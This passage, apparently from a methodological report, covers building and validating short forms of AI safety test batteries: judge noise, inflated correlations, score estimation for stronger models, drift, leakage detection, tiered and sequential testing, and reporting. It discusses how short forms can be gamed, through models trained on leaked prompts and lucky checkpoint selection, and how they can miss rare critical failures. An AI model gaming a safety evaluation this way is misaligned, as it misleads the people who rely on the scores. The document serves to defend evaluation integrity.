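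Some of these changes cancel out in the total score. If the changes are independent and equally likely in either direction, a 25-item score would typically change by about 3 points at the lower rate of disagreement and 10 points at the higher one. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, the higher rate would move the score by less than 2 points. A 25-item test with an unstable judge could therefore show a large improvement between two runs of the same model.

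Choosing the most informative prompts may increase this noise, because it favors prompts that a model has an even chance of passing. These are likely to include many borderline requests whose verdicts change from run to run. Larsen found that, within each model, prompts with higher rates of compliance had less stable verdicts. Verdicts were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for a group of 15 prompts about self-harm.

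A score can also change because the model itself has changed. One endpoint's verdicts changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over two months, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expected ordinary variation to change only 2.0%. An evaluator needs to know how often verdicts normally change to recognize such a case.

To measure that rate, the evaluator can run the short form several times on one model and judge each new set of responses. Five runs of a 25-item form cost about $5 at the earlier estimate. The responses have to be new. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first exact copies, because a gateway between the researcher and the judges had stored earlier replies. This made the judges look perfectly consistent.

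Judging the same stored responses again doesn't measure this variation either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. Those identical scores gave a reliability of 1.000, however bad the judge was. The study instead varied the wording of the scoring instructions, which shows how much a verdict depends on one evaluator's wording. An evaluator can do the same for a 25-item form with little extra work, and a person should read any response whose verdict changes.

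## Testing the short form before relying on it

A short form can reproduce the full battery's scores closely on one set of models and badly on the next, so it needs its own evidence beyond the evidence for the full battery. Two of the most revealing tests are running the short form separately and trying it on models that are newer than the calibration models or come from other developers. Neither Spagliardi and colleagues nor Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report either test.

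### Common faults in shortened tests

*On the sins of short-form development* describes two general faults and nine specific ones. The general faults are assuming that evidence for the full test also applies to the short one, and that a shorter test needs less evidence. The specific faults concern what developers keep, how they check it, and whether the result is worth using, and all nine have a counterpart in safety testing.

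| Fault in a shortened test | Check on a safety short form |
|---|---|
| The full test was poorly validated | Find out what the full battery measures |
| Content of the full test is missing | Compare the chosen prompts with the full list of harms |
| Content within a trait has narrowed | Look for near-duplicates within each category |
| Separate traits have merged | Score harmful and harmless requests separately |
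| Scores for single traits are unreliable | Calculate the error of every score to be reported |
| Agreement with the full test comes from a single sitting | Run the short form separately |
| No independent sample | Test on models that played no part in choosing prompts |
| No classification rates | Count models on the wrong side of the threshold |
| Savings too small to justify the loss | Compare the cost with that of a random set |

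A short form can copy a flawed score very accurately, which makes it easy to overlook that the full test was poorly validated. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether the HarmBench score measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They analyzed 81 models' results on 398 prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 requests for copyrighted text. An IRT model with a separate ability for each kind of request predicted held-out responses with an error of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-ability version. A short form that reproduces the HarmBench score perfectly would still mix these abilities.

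Psychologists who defend short scales argue that critics often use the wrong measure of reliability. The usual coefficient, alpha, depends on how closely the answers to different questions agree. A scale that covers a broad trait with four deliberately different questions will have a low alpha, even if people would give the same answers a month later. Giving the scale twice and comparing the scores is a fairer test. This argument applies well to safety batteries, because prompts about fraud, weapons and self-harm can be worth including even if a model's responses to them don't agree closely.

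A short scale can also have a high alpha. Widaman, Little and colleagues (2011) describe a six-item form of the ten-item Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which 6,753 people answered. The average correlation between items was 0.468, which implies an alpha of about 0.84. But neither alpha nor a repeat run shows whether content is missing, as the earlier form of 40 fraud prompts illustrates.

### Correlations inflated by shared noise

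Researchers often run the full battery once, calculate a short-form score from the responses to the chosen prompts, and correlate it with the full-battery score. Because those responses count in both scores, chance variation in them makes the correlation higher than it would be if the short form had been run separately.

In an extreme case, all models are equally safe and every difference between their scores is noise. If each prompt adds independent noise with variance σ², a short form of k prompts has variance kσ² and the full battery of n prompts has variance nσ². The covariance between the two scores is the variance of the part they share, kσ². Their correlation is therefore

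kσ² / √(kσ² × nσ²) = √(k/n)

A form with a tenth of the prompts would correlate at 0.32 with the full battery even if both scores were pure noise, because the full battery includes those prompts. The figure is 0.45 for 20 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, 0.21 for 17 of the 400 in HarmBench, and 0.03 for six of the 5,694 in AIR-Bench 2024. Shared noise therefore can't explain the high correlation on AIR-Bench.

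The formula assumes that all prompts are equally noisy. Suppose every model has a 50% chance of passing each of the 40 chosen prompts and a 98% chance of passing each of the other 360. The chosen prompts supply 59% of the variance in the full score, and noise alone produces a correlation of 0.77 between the short and full scores. Choosing the prompts on which models disagree most can therefore raise the correlation more than choosing at random, even when those prompts are no better as measures.

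When models really differ, the inflation grows as the differences between them shrink, so it is largest where evaluators most need an accurate figure. In the varied pool from the earlier reliability example, a random 40-prompt form correlates at about 0.93 with the battery that contains it and 0.91 with the other 360 prompts. In that example's pool of similar models, the two correlations are 0.52 and 0.35.

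*Part-Whole Correlations and Test Reliability* (Tucker, 1951) includes a table of the correlations to expect between part and whole for tests of a given reliability and parts of a given size. An evaluator can get a similar benchmark by drawing many random short forms from the same results. Part-whole inflation also affects correlations between a single item and the total. According to *Part-whole inflation*, in the documentation for the test-analysis program Lertap, the effect is minimal in long tests but can be noticeable in tests with about 30 items or fewer.

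P. Levy published a correction in 1967 that removes the shared error from the covariance. For a short form of interchangeable prompts, it amounts to

corrected r = r − (1 − r_S) × s_S / s_F

where r is the observed correlation, r_S is the reliability of the short form, and s_S and s_F are the standard deviations of the short and full scores, counted in failures. In the pool of similar models, these values are 0.52, 0.18, 2.8 and 14.4, and the corrected correlation is 0.36. The result depends on a good estimate of reliability, and the formula is easy to misuse. *Clarifying problems and offering solutions for correlated error when assessing the validity* (2008) reports that researchers had applied it to the wrong level of data and corrected too much.

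A cleaner remedy is to run the short form separately and compare each model's new score with its score from the earlier run of the full battery. The two scores then don't share chance differences in the model's responses or the judge's verdicts on them. For 40 prompts and 50 models, this costs about $80 at the earlier estimate of four cents per response.

The two scores still share 40 prompts, so if a model happens to be unusually weak on those, both scores will be worse. This doesn't matter if the evaluator wants to predict the score on these 400 prompts. To support a claim about harmful requests in general, the evaluator should compare the score from the new run with the score on the 360 prompts that the short form left out.

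Neither safety study describes using Levy's correction or a separate run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response from each model to each prompt, and Spagliardi and colleagues took the short and full scores from the same table of responses. Both studies tested on held-out models, but this doesn't remove the noise shared by a held-out model's short and full scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried 16 hosted models again on 500 prompts, but did so to check the models' identity.

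### Estimating the scores of stronger models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from at most 50 questions. They used 19 capability benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. In one experiment, they treated a random three quarters of the models as known and estimated the scores of the rest. In a harder one, they treated the lowest-scoring half as known and estimated the scores of the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

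The table gives the average error for five of the methods, in percentage points.

| Method, with 50 questions | New models resemble known ones | New models are stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When new models resembled the known ones, simple regression did very well. The researchers picked questions at random and used the known models to learn how the answers related to the full score. This reduced the error by an average of 37% across the benchmarks. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets raised the reduction only to 42%, so the choice of questions mattered much less than the regression.

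When new models were stronger, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average. Even with 200 questions, the regression was off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average in this experiment, although the combined version of tinyBenchmarks came close.

Regression fails here because it is fitted only to the relationship between weaker models' answers and their full scores. Bowyer and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their method, which tended to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest. If safety scores behave the same way, regression would make an exceptionally safe model look less safe than it is and, more dangerously, make a model that had lost most of its refusals look safer than it is.

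AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, is the researchers' own adaptation of an existing statistical method. It starts with the plain average over random prompts and then corrects for how hard those prompts happened to be. To judge how hard they are, the evaluator fits a regression for each new model, which predicts its result on a prompt from earlier models' results on that prompt. The estimate is

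m + (1 − n/N)(q − s)

where m is the new model's measured failure rate on n random prompts from a battery of N. The average predicted failure rate is s on those n prompts and q on the others.

Suppose a model fails four of 40 random prompts, or 10%. The regression predicts a failure rate of 12% on those 40 prompts and 9% on the other 360. This suggests the sample was harder than the rest of the battery, so the estimate falls to 10% + 0.9 × (9% − 12%), or 7.3%.

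AIPW is more robust because it uses the predictions only to compare two groups of prompts. If every prediction is 5 points too high, q and s rise equally and the estimate stays the same. If the regression doesn't separate easy prompts from hard ones, q and s are about equal and the estimate is close to the plain average. AIPW did better than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks even when new models were stronger.

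But the improvement was modest. With 50 questions, AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. With 200, the reductions were 12% and 2%. AIPW also relies on random sampling, so it can't correct scores from a form made up of the most informative prompts. And a safe model may fail only one or two of 40 prompts, which provides very little information for fitting the regression.

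An evaluator can also run more random prompts. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that no method beats a plain average over twice as many questions, even when models are similar. Their average errors don't fully support this, since regression with 50 questions had an error of 2.9 points and the plain average with 100 had 3.3. But at four cents per response, the 50 extra responses cost $2, and the plain average doesn't depend on the new model resembling earlier ones.

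Bowyer and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment and also found that the AIPW approach worked best for stronger models, though it did worse than their own method when models were similar to the calibration models. When they held out whole model families instead, their method generally still did better, but by a smaller margin. They advise against using their short tests on models much better or worse than the calibration models, because such a model might pass or fail every question.

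### Tests on later releases

Splitting models by score is a harsher test than splitting them by release date, because new releases include small and weak models. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) used older models' results to choose a few whole benchmarks, then used those benchmarks to predict newer models' scores on the rest. With five benchmarks, Smola's recommended selection method was the most accurate on two of three collections of results and close to the best on the third. A method based on mutual information did worse on all three. Each result comes from a single cutoff date, and Smola doesn't establish how quickly a selection goes out of date. Predictions were usually less accurate for model families with no members in the calibration set.

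Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, estimated benchmark scores for 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five known scores for the model itself. The median error was 4.83 points, compared with 4.6 points in a separate test that hid scores at random, so predicting new releases was not much harder.

*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) found similar stability in tests of models that process images and text. Five benchmarks were chosen using results from the 132 oldest models, and their model rankings kept a correlation of about 0.99 with the full set's rankings as newer models were added. But five random benchmarks averaged about 0.97, so almost any choice would have looked stable.

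These three studies give some reassurance that short forms remain valid over time, but less for those made up of individual prompts rather than whole benchmarks. A benchmark score usually averages over many questions, so it is much less noisy than the score for a single response. All three studies also mostly concern capabilities, where newer models usually score higher.

Safety scores don't improve so steadily. *The Moving Target* (2026) tracked successive generations of open chat models on a set of trust benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons between consecutive generations, scores changed by 8.0 points on average, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. A new model could therefore fall above or below the calibration range.

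The two safety studies can't show how well their short forms would work on such a model. Both split their models at random, so a held-out model usually had close relatives in the calibration set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a pool that included many Alibaba models and 19 from Mistral, and none of its Anthropic models was later than version 4.5. They warn that the same items may not remain informative for future models. Spagliardi and colleagues also describe item properties as specific to the models tested.

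An evaluator could fill part of this gap without querying any models, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide their response data. The evaluator would choose prompts using models released before a cutoff date, then test those prompts on later models. The evaluator could then leave out one developer's models at a time, starting with Alibaba's. Removing Alibaba's would still leave 156 models for calibration.

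### How a short form stops working

A short form can lose precision as models improve. In the HELM Safety results that Stewart and colleagues studied, three of the four sets of harmful requests had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, with almost every model passing almost every item. Suppose a form has 25 prompts, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. The standard error of the estimated ability is 0.20 for a model with an ability of 0, but 0.75 for a model with an ability of 2, so the form can no longer separate models that good.

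The relative difficulty of prompts can also change. If developers train their models to refuse one kind of fraud, prompts about it become easier while the rest stay as hard as before. An evaluator who still uses the old difficulties will give new models too much credit for passing the fraud prompts. Attacks change too, and a short form built from last year's attacks may miss one that works on most current models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, lists transfer to newer models and other model families as an unsolved problem.

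A small fixed set is also easier to leak or to train on. Suppose a model fails 10% of the 400 prompts in the example battery, and a published short form contains 25 of the 400. If the model learns to refuse those 25 prompts and doesn't change otherwise, its failure rate drops to zero on the short form but only to about 9.4% on the full battery.

Reusing a short form can mislead a developer even if no prompts leak. Suppose a developer tests 50 checkpoints on the same 40 prompts, and each checkpoint has a true failure rate of 10%. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one checkpoint passed every prompt would be about 53%. Related checkpoints share many failures, which lowers that chance, but picking the best score still favors checkpoints that got lucky. The developer should therefore test the chosen checkpoint on other prompts before trusting its score.

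### Checking old prompts on new models

To find out whether item properties have changed, an evaluator has to run the prompts on new models and estimate the properties again. Discrimination estimates are too unstable when only a few new models are available, but pass rates can reveal large changes. Suppose the old IRT model gives each of ten new models an even chance of passing a prompt. The chance that at least nine pass or at most one passes is then only 2%. On a 40-prompt form, about one prompt would look this unusual by chance, so several such prompts are better evidence of change than one.

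Stewart and colleagues used a method that separates changes in particular prompts from overall differences in safety. They sorted models into three bands of estimated ability and checked whether OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11 had different pass rates on the same prompt within a band. They found differences on a handful of HarmBench prompts, but most of these disappeared when they matched models by ability on the relevant kind of request, such as copyright, instead of by overall ability. An evaluator can compare old and new models in the same way, but a difference may mean only that the battery mixes several traits.

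Repeated runs of the same prompt can separate real change from noise. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The evaluator divides the change in a prompt's failure rate by the standard error of that change, and a result above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as reliable. If a model fails a prompt in one of ten runs and its successor fails it in six of ten, the index is about 2.7. Checking each prompt this way can reveal a serious new failure even if improvements on other prompts keep the total score the same.

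To detect leakage, an evaluator can write new prompts to the same specification and keep them private. A model that does much better on the old prompts may have trained on them. But small sets can detect only large gaps. If each set has 40 prompts and the model fails none of the old ones, it must fail at least six of the new ones for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Rewording the old prompts gives a more precise comparison, because each new version can be compared with its original. *The Wording Effect* (2026) used this approach for mathematical reasoning and factual recall, with 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. The researchers checked that each reworded problem had the same answer as the original before giving it to a model. For a safety form, a person would have to check that each version asks for the same harmful help. Rewordings could still miss leakage if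 training on the original prompts also taught the model to refuse close variants, so some entirely new prompts are worth including.

The fresh prompts may also be harder. An evaluator can check this by running both sets on reference models whose weights were frozen before the short form was created. If those models fail both sets equally often but a new model fails only the fresh one, leakage or training on the old prompts becomes a more likely explanation.

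Reference models can also reveal changes in the judge. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied people's votes on pairs of chatbot responses. For 17 of 18 models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly over time, and the average increase across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. That fell to 0.19 points when the researchers subtracted the trend in other unchanged models. A safety evaluator can apply the same correction by rerunning a few open models with fixed weights and judging their new responses alongside those of the model under test.

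### When to reject a short form

The first of these tests takes the fewest resources. The evaluator should choose the limits before seeing any results, based on the decision the short form will inform.

1. State what the score will be used for and how large an error is acceptable. Reject the short form if even the full battery can't support that use.

2. Add up the cost of choosing, checking and judging the prompts. Reject the short form if running the full battery, or a somewhat larger random sample, would cost about the same.

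3. Read every chosen prompt alongside the list of harms. Reject the form if it has no prompts for a harm or trait that its score claims to cover, or if it has lost critical items that no other test includes.

4. Compare the form with stratified random sets of the same length, on models that played no part in choosing the prompts. If it does no better than a typical random set, use a random set instead. Look at the largest errors as well as the average, because *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) warns of a persistent risk of large errors in shortened benchmarks. Reject the form if an error of that size could reverse the decision.

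5. Run the form separately and compare the result with the prompts it left out. Reject it for comparing models if its minimum detectable difference is larger than the differences that matter.

6. For a pass-or-fail decision, count the models that fail the full battery but pass the short form. Reject the form if the plausible rate of such mistakes is too high. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of unsafe models would pass takes 59 unsafe models, none of which pass. On Anthropic Red Team, only ten of the 77 models scored 95% or lower. If those were the unsafe ones and the short form caught all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

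7. Choose the prompts again without the newest models, then without each major developer in turn, and test each new form on the models left out. Reject the method if its errors on any of these groups exceed the limit, or if a plain average over random prompts is more accurate for the newest models.

8. Run old and fresh prompts on the newest models and on unchanged reference models. Reject the old form if new models do clearly better on its prompts than on the fresh ones and the reference models don't.

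## Using a short form alongside the full battery

A short form works best as a check between runs of the full battery. A developer can give it to every checkpoint and minor update, and run the full battery before a release or whenever a short-form result suggests a problem. Since a false alarm leads to a full run, it is soon corrected, but a miss can go unnoticed until the next full run. The evaluator should therefore accept many false alarms to reduce misses.

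### When to run the full battery

Evaluators of AI capabilities already divide the work similarly. According to *Are We Testing Too Much?*, researchers often need complete runs for formal reporting so they can compare their results with leaderboards and earlier papers, while shortened benchmarks save money during development and screening. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a comparable division for models that could cause large-scale harm. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter evaluations at early trigger points and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

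A new round of fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a failure on a critical item is reason enough to run the full battery, without any statistics. The evaluator can also set a limit on failures in a random short form and run the full battery if the model reaches it. The table shows how often a model would reach two possible limits on 40 random prompts.

| True failure rate | Two or more failures | Three or more failures |
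|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 60% | 32% |
| 10% | 92% | 78% |

If a model needs three failures on the short form to trigger a full run, two thirds of models that fail 5% of prompts won't get one. Lowering the limit to two triggers a full run for most of them, but also an unnecessary one for about one in five models that fail 2% of prompts. A full run of the example battery costs about $16, so two is the better limit.

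### Tiered testing

Tiered testing gives every model a small test and sends only some models on to larger ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) introduced an early version for language models, Flash-HELM, to reduce the computation needed to run HELM, a broad suite of capability benchmarks. A new model starts with a sample of 20 questions. Testing stops if the model ranks so low that sampling error is very unlikely to have kept it out of a higher tier. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, then 200, then 1,000, and finally to the full set. On seven new models, Flash-HELM produced ranks close to those from the full set with up to 200 times less computation.

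Screening with a short form suits a developer with dozens of checkpoints, since most of them will never be released. If the developer drops every checkpoint that fails three or more of 20 random prompts, one with a true failure rate of 5% has an 8% chance of being dropped. One with a true failure rate of 20% has a 21% chance of passing, but the developer then runs a longer test on it, so this mistake only adds some extra prompts.

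The same paper found that HELM's rankings depended heavily on which datasets it included and much less on how many questions came from each. It advises against saving money by dropping whole datasets. In a safety battery, each stage should likewise keep all the harm categories and use fewer prompts from each.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

In sequential testing, the evaluator decides after each response whether to continue. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that when one of the two hypotheses being compared is true, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

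For the release rule that allows 2% failures, an evaluator might call a true rate of 1% acceptable and 4% unacceptable. The evaluator also chooses two risks, here a 5% chance of passing the 4% model and a 10% chance of rejecting the 1% model. Random prompts then go to the model one at a time, and the evaluator keeps track of

R = (probability of the results if the rate is 1%) / (probability of the results if the rate is 4%)

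R starts at 1. Each safe response multiplies it by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. The evaluator passes the model when R reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18 and rejects it when R falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.105. *ConSol* (2025), which applies Wald's test to repeated answers from language models, gives the same thresholds for these risks.

| Failures so far | Reject if the latest came by prompt | Pass if there are no more by prompt |
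|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 94 |
| 1 | – | 140 |
| 2 | 18 | 187 |
| 3 | 64 | 233 |
| 4 | 111 | 279 |

The rule needs about 155 prompts on average for a model with a true failure rate of 1% and about 95 for a model with a rate of 4%. A fixed-length test with the same limits on the risk of error would need 227 prompts and allow up to four failures. Those limits don't apply to models with rates between 1% and 4%. A model at the 2% limit needs about 190 prompts on average and passes slightly more than half the time.

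Distinguishing between failure rates that are closer together takes many tests, even when the model never fails. The formulas in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) give 595 as the number of consecutive safe responses needed to favor a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by 20 to 1. A run of 299 is enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but not to favor 0.5% that strongly, because a model with a 0.5% rate would seldom produce such a long run either.

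Wald's rule sets no maximum length, so the evaluator needs a cap and a verdict for tests that reach it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses "inconclusive" as a third verdict when checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse. For a safety battery, an inconclusive result on the short form is a good reason to run the full battery.

An ordinary significance test doesn't allow for repeated checks like this. If two models are equally safe and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of a false finding is about 14%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, avoid this with a method from clinical trials that applies a stricter threshold at each check, about 1.6% for five checks. They suggest using it to sort checkpoints, among other uses. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text,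 stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%.

Stopping a safety test once its estimate is precise creates a different risk. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test when the uncertainty interval around the score is narrow enough. In nine trials, each planned as about 200 items with ten runs per item, the tool would have cut 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in three trials it stopped after 142 runs or fewer, so at least 58 of the 200 items never ran. Skipping those items does little harm to the average, but any of them could have revealed a serious failure.

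The tool has a safeguard for rare events. When the measured rate is below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, but Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. In one simulation, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time, so a narrow interval does not prove that an estimate is accurate.

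Early results can also come from too few categories. In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) allow no verdict until the test has covered every group of tasks roughly in proportion to its size. They replayed finished benchmarks for AI agents as if the runs had stopped early. On three benchmarks, about 20% of the tasks was enough to reach the full run's conclusions within the paper's error limits. A fourth benchmark needed 90%, and on a fifth, too many comparisons were still undecided at 95%.

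Every critical item has to be run, whatever the stopping rule. More than nine times in ten, Wald's test would pass a model that fails four of the 400 example prompts, even if all four were weapons requests.

### A plan with 80 prompts

For the 400-prompt example battery, an evaluator could test each minor release with 80 prompts. Forty are fixed, five per category, chosen for how informative they are. The other 40 are a random panel, also five per category, drawn again for each release from all 50 prompts in the category. The evaluator runs the critical items in addition to these 80, and runs the full battery before every major release.

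Evaluators use the fixed prompts to compare versions, and the random panel to estimate the failure rate on the full battery and to test the easy prompts that selection by information leaves out.

If a model fails five of the 50 prompts in one category, a single panel has a 58% chance of missing all five, as calculated earlier. The chance that every panel so far has missed them falls with each release, and it falls faster if no panel repeats a prompt from an earlier one.

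| Releases tested | All five missed, panels without overlap | All five missed, independent panels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 7% | 11% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 6% |

After ten releases, panels without overlap have covered the whole battery, and the evaluator can shuffle the prompts and start again. These figures assume that the weakness persists and that the model fails the same five prompts every time. If an update moves the weakness to other prompts, the earlier panels do not help detect it.

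Under this plan, a weakness may ship before anyone finds it. On average, a weakness of this size would get through slightly more than one release before a panel detected it. That delay is acceptable only for failures that are not serious enough for the critical list.

The fixed and random halves need separate scores. If a model fails 5% of the full battery but 30% of the informative prompts, it will fail about 12 of the 40 fixed prompts and two of the 40 random ones. The combined score, 14 of 80 or 17.5%, doesn't estimate the model's failure rate on the battery or anything else of interest. The evaluator should report the random half as a failure rate with its interval, and the fixed half only as a comparison with earlier versions or as an ability estimate.

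The random half is poorly suited to comparing versions. With different prompts each time and a true rate of 5%, the standard error of the difference between two releases is almost 5 percentage points. The evaluator also can't pool five panels into one score for the current model, because a different version answered each panel. But any panel prompt that a release fails can go onto a list that every later release has to answer. That list needs its own score too, because the evaluator chose only prompts that an earlier release had failed.

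The evaluator should draw each panel only after the developer has settled on a release candidate, so the developer can't train on the panel or use it to choose between candidates.

For plain requests answered once and judged automatically, the plan saves less than $13 per release, which is too little to justify it. The saving rises to about $700 when each prompt also runs under ten attacks with five repeats. If a person reads every response to the plain requests, 80 responses take under three hours and 400 take more than 13 hours.

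### Static and adaptive forms in use

The fixed part of this plan is a static form, though an adaptive test could replace it. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive selection when efficiency and accurate rankings matter most, and static forms when comparability and simplicity matter most. Comparing successive releases therefore calls for a static form, which the evaluator can reuse unchanged.

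A very short adaptive test isn't much safer from leaks than a fixed one. The standard procedure starts every model with the same prompt, and the model's answer to each prompt determines which of two prompts comes next. A six-prompt test can therefore use at most 63 different prompts (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), even if the battery has 5,694. A developer who knew those 63 could prepare a model for every possible version of the test. Selecting prompts partly at random reduces this exposure but makes the test slightly less precise.

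An outside auditor can check the result of a static test by sending the same prompts and comparing the responses. To check the result of an adaptive test, the auditor also needs the item properties, the selection software and the judge's verdicts in order, because one different verdict can change every later prompt. *Are We Testing Too Much?* stresses the need for complete logs for this reason.

A common set of prompts also helps auditors notice when a company has replaced a model without saying so. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 chosen prompts to each of 16 hosted models and matched the results with earlier records. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models whose identity they could test. Estimated ability alone can't always distinguish one model from another. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close in ability for a 40-item test to separate on any of the eight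 benchmarks, yet the two models in each of those pairs typically differed on about 1,000 individual items.

An evaluator who wants the efficiency of an adaptive test can still give every model the same block of prompts first. The shared block allows direct comparison and auditing, and the adaptive part improves the estimate of ability.

### The case for wide adoption

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want developers to use short tests to check models continuously. Developers usually run benchmarks at the end of training and at a few points before it, so a change in safety between those points can go unnoticed. The researchers also argue that short tests would let small laboratories and independent auditors evaluate more models with limited computing power, and could help extend testing to languages with few resources.

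A short form saves the most money when testing is repeated. At four cents per response, the full suite of 5,255 items costs about $210 per model, and the three short tests together cost $3. For 50 checkpoints, that is about $10,500 against $150. An auditor who tests one model once saves only about $200 and loses much of the detail, so the case for a short form is weaker. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest spending the savings on covering more benchmarks, which would make up for some of the lost detail.

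Small laboratories can also use the item estimates and short tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues release, instead of collecting results from 192 models themselves. But the researchers caution that each new setting requires its own calibration and validation. A laboratory working in a language for which no calibration exists would have to collect model results in that language first, or use random prompts.

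They recommend that leading laboratories adopt these tools, but they also say that serious safety claims need evidence that scores agree with other measures and predict later behavior. They say safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface" of such work.

### Whether the cheap score will replace the full one

A developer under time pressure may be tempted to treat a good score on the short form as sufficient for release. The evidence on whether this will happen is indirect, since neither of the two safety studies tracked how developers used short forms.

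Some proposals would make short forms more likely to replace full batteries. *Are We Testing Too Much?* suggests that designers of new benchmarks publish a compact set from the start, instead of a large one to be shortened later, and that new versions of old benchmarks drop overly easy items. This is sensible for capability tests, but in safety tests it would remove many of the prompts that catch rare failures, and evaluators would have no full battery to return to when a trigger fires.

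Developers still need full results for leaderboards and comparisons with earlier work. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that developers will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A short form that misses a cluster of weapons failures more than half the time could hardly do that. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers must define their risk tiers in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release.

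The code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and a general requirement for good methods doesn't specify how many prompts a test must have. A more reliable protection is a rule, written before testing starts, that a short form can delay a release or trigger a full run but can never approve a release by itself. Under this rule, a developer with a favorable short score would still have to run the full battery before release.

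### What a report should state

Readers can judge a short-form result only if they know its purpose and what the short form left out. Huang and Shen propose recording, with every partial result, the decision, the rule behind it, the groups of tasks covered and the remaining uncertainty. The table adapts this idea to the 80-prompt plan, using invented results.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
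| Intended use | Check a minor update for regressions; not evidence for approving a major release |
| Items and how they were chosen | 40 fixed prompts chosen for information and 40 drawn at random after the candidate was final, each with five per category; plain English requests, answered once |
| Calibration models and dates | 60 models from nine developers, released from March 2025 to June 2026 |
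| Judge | One language model, with its version and its error rates on human-labeled responses |
| Comparison with the last version | Fixed prompts: 9 failures against 12; one new failure and four corrected ones; no significant difference (p = 0.38) |
| Estimated failure rate | Random prompts: 2 failures in 40; 95% interval from 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Categories untested | No harm category without prompts, but too few for category scores; jailbreaks, other languages and over-refusal untested |
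| Critical items | 15 run and read by a person; one failure, on a weapons request |
| Decision | Update held; full battery started because of the critical failure and the two random failures |

If the evaluator used a stopping rule, the report should also give its thresholds and the number of prompts at which the test stopped. The prompts themselves can stay private, as long as an auditor can access both them and the responses.
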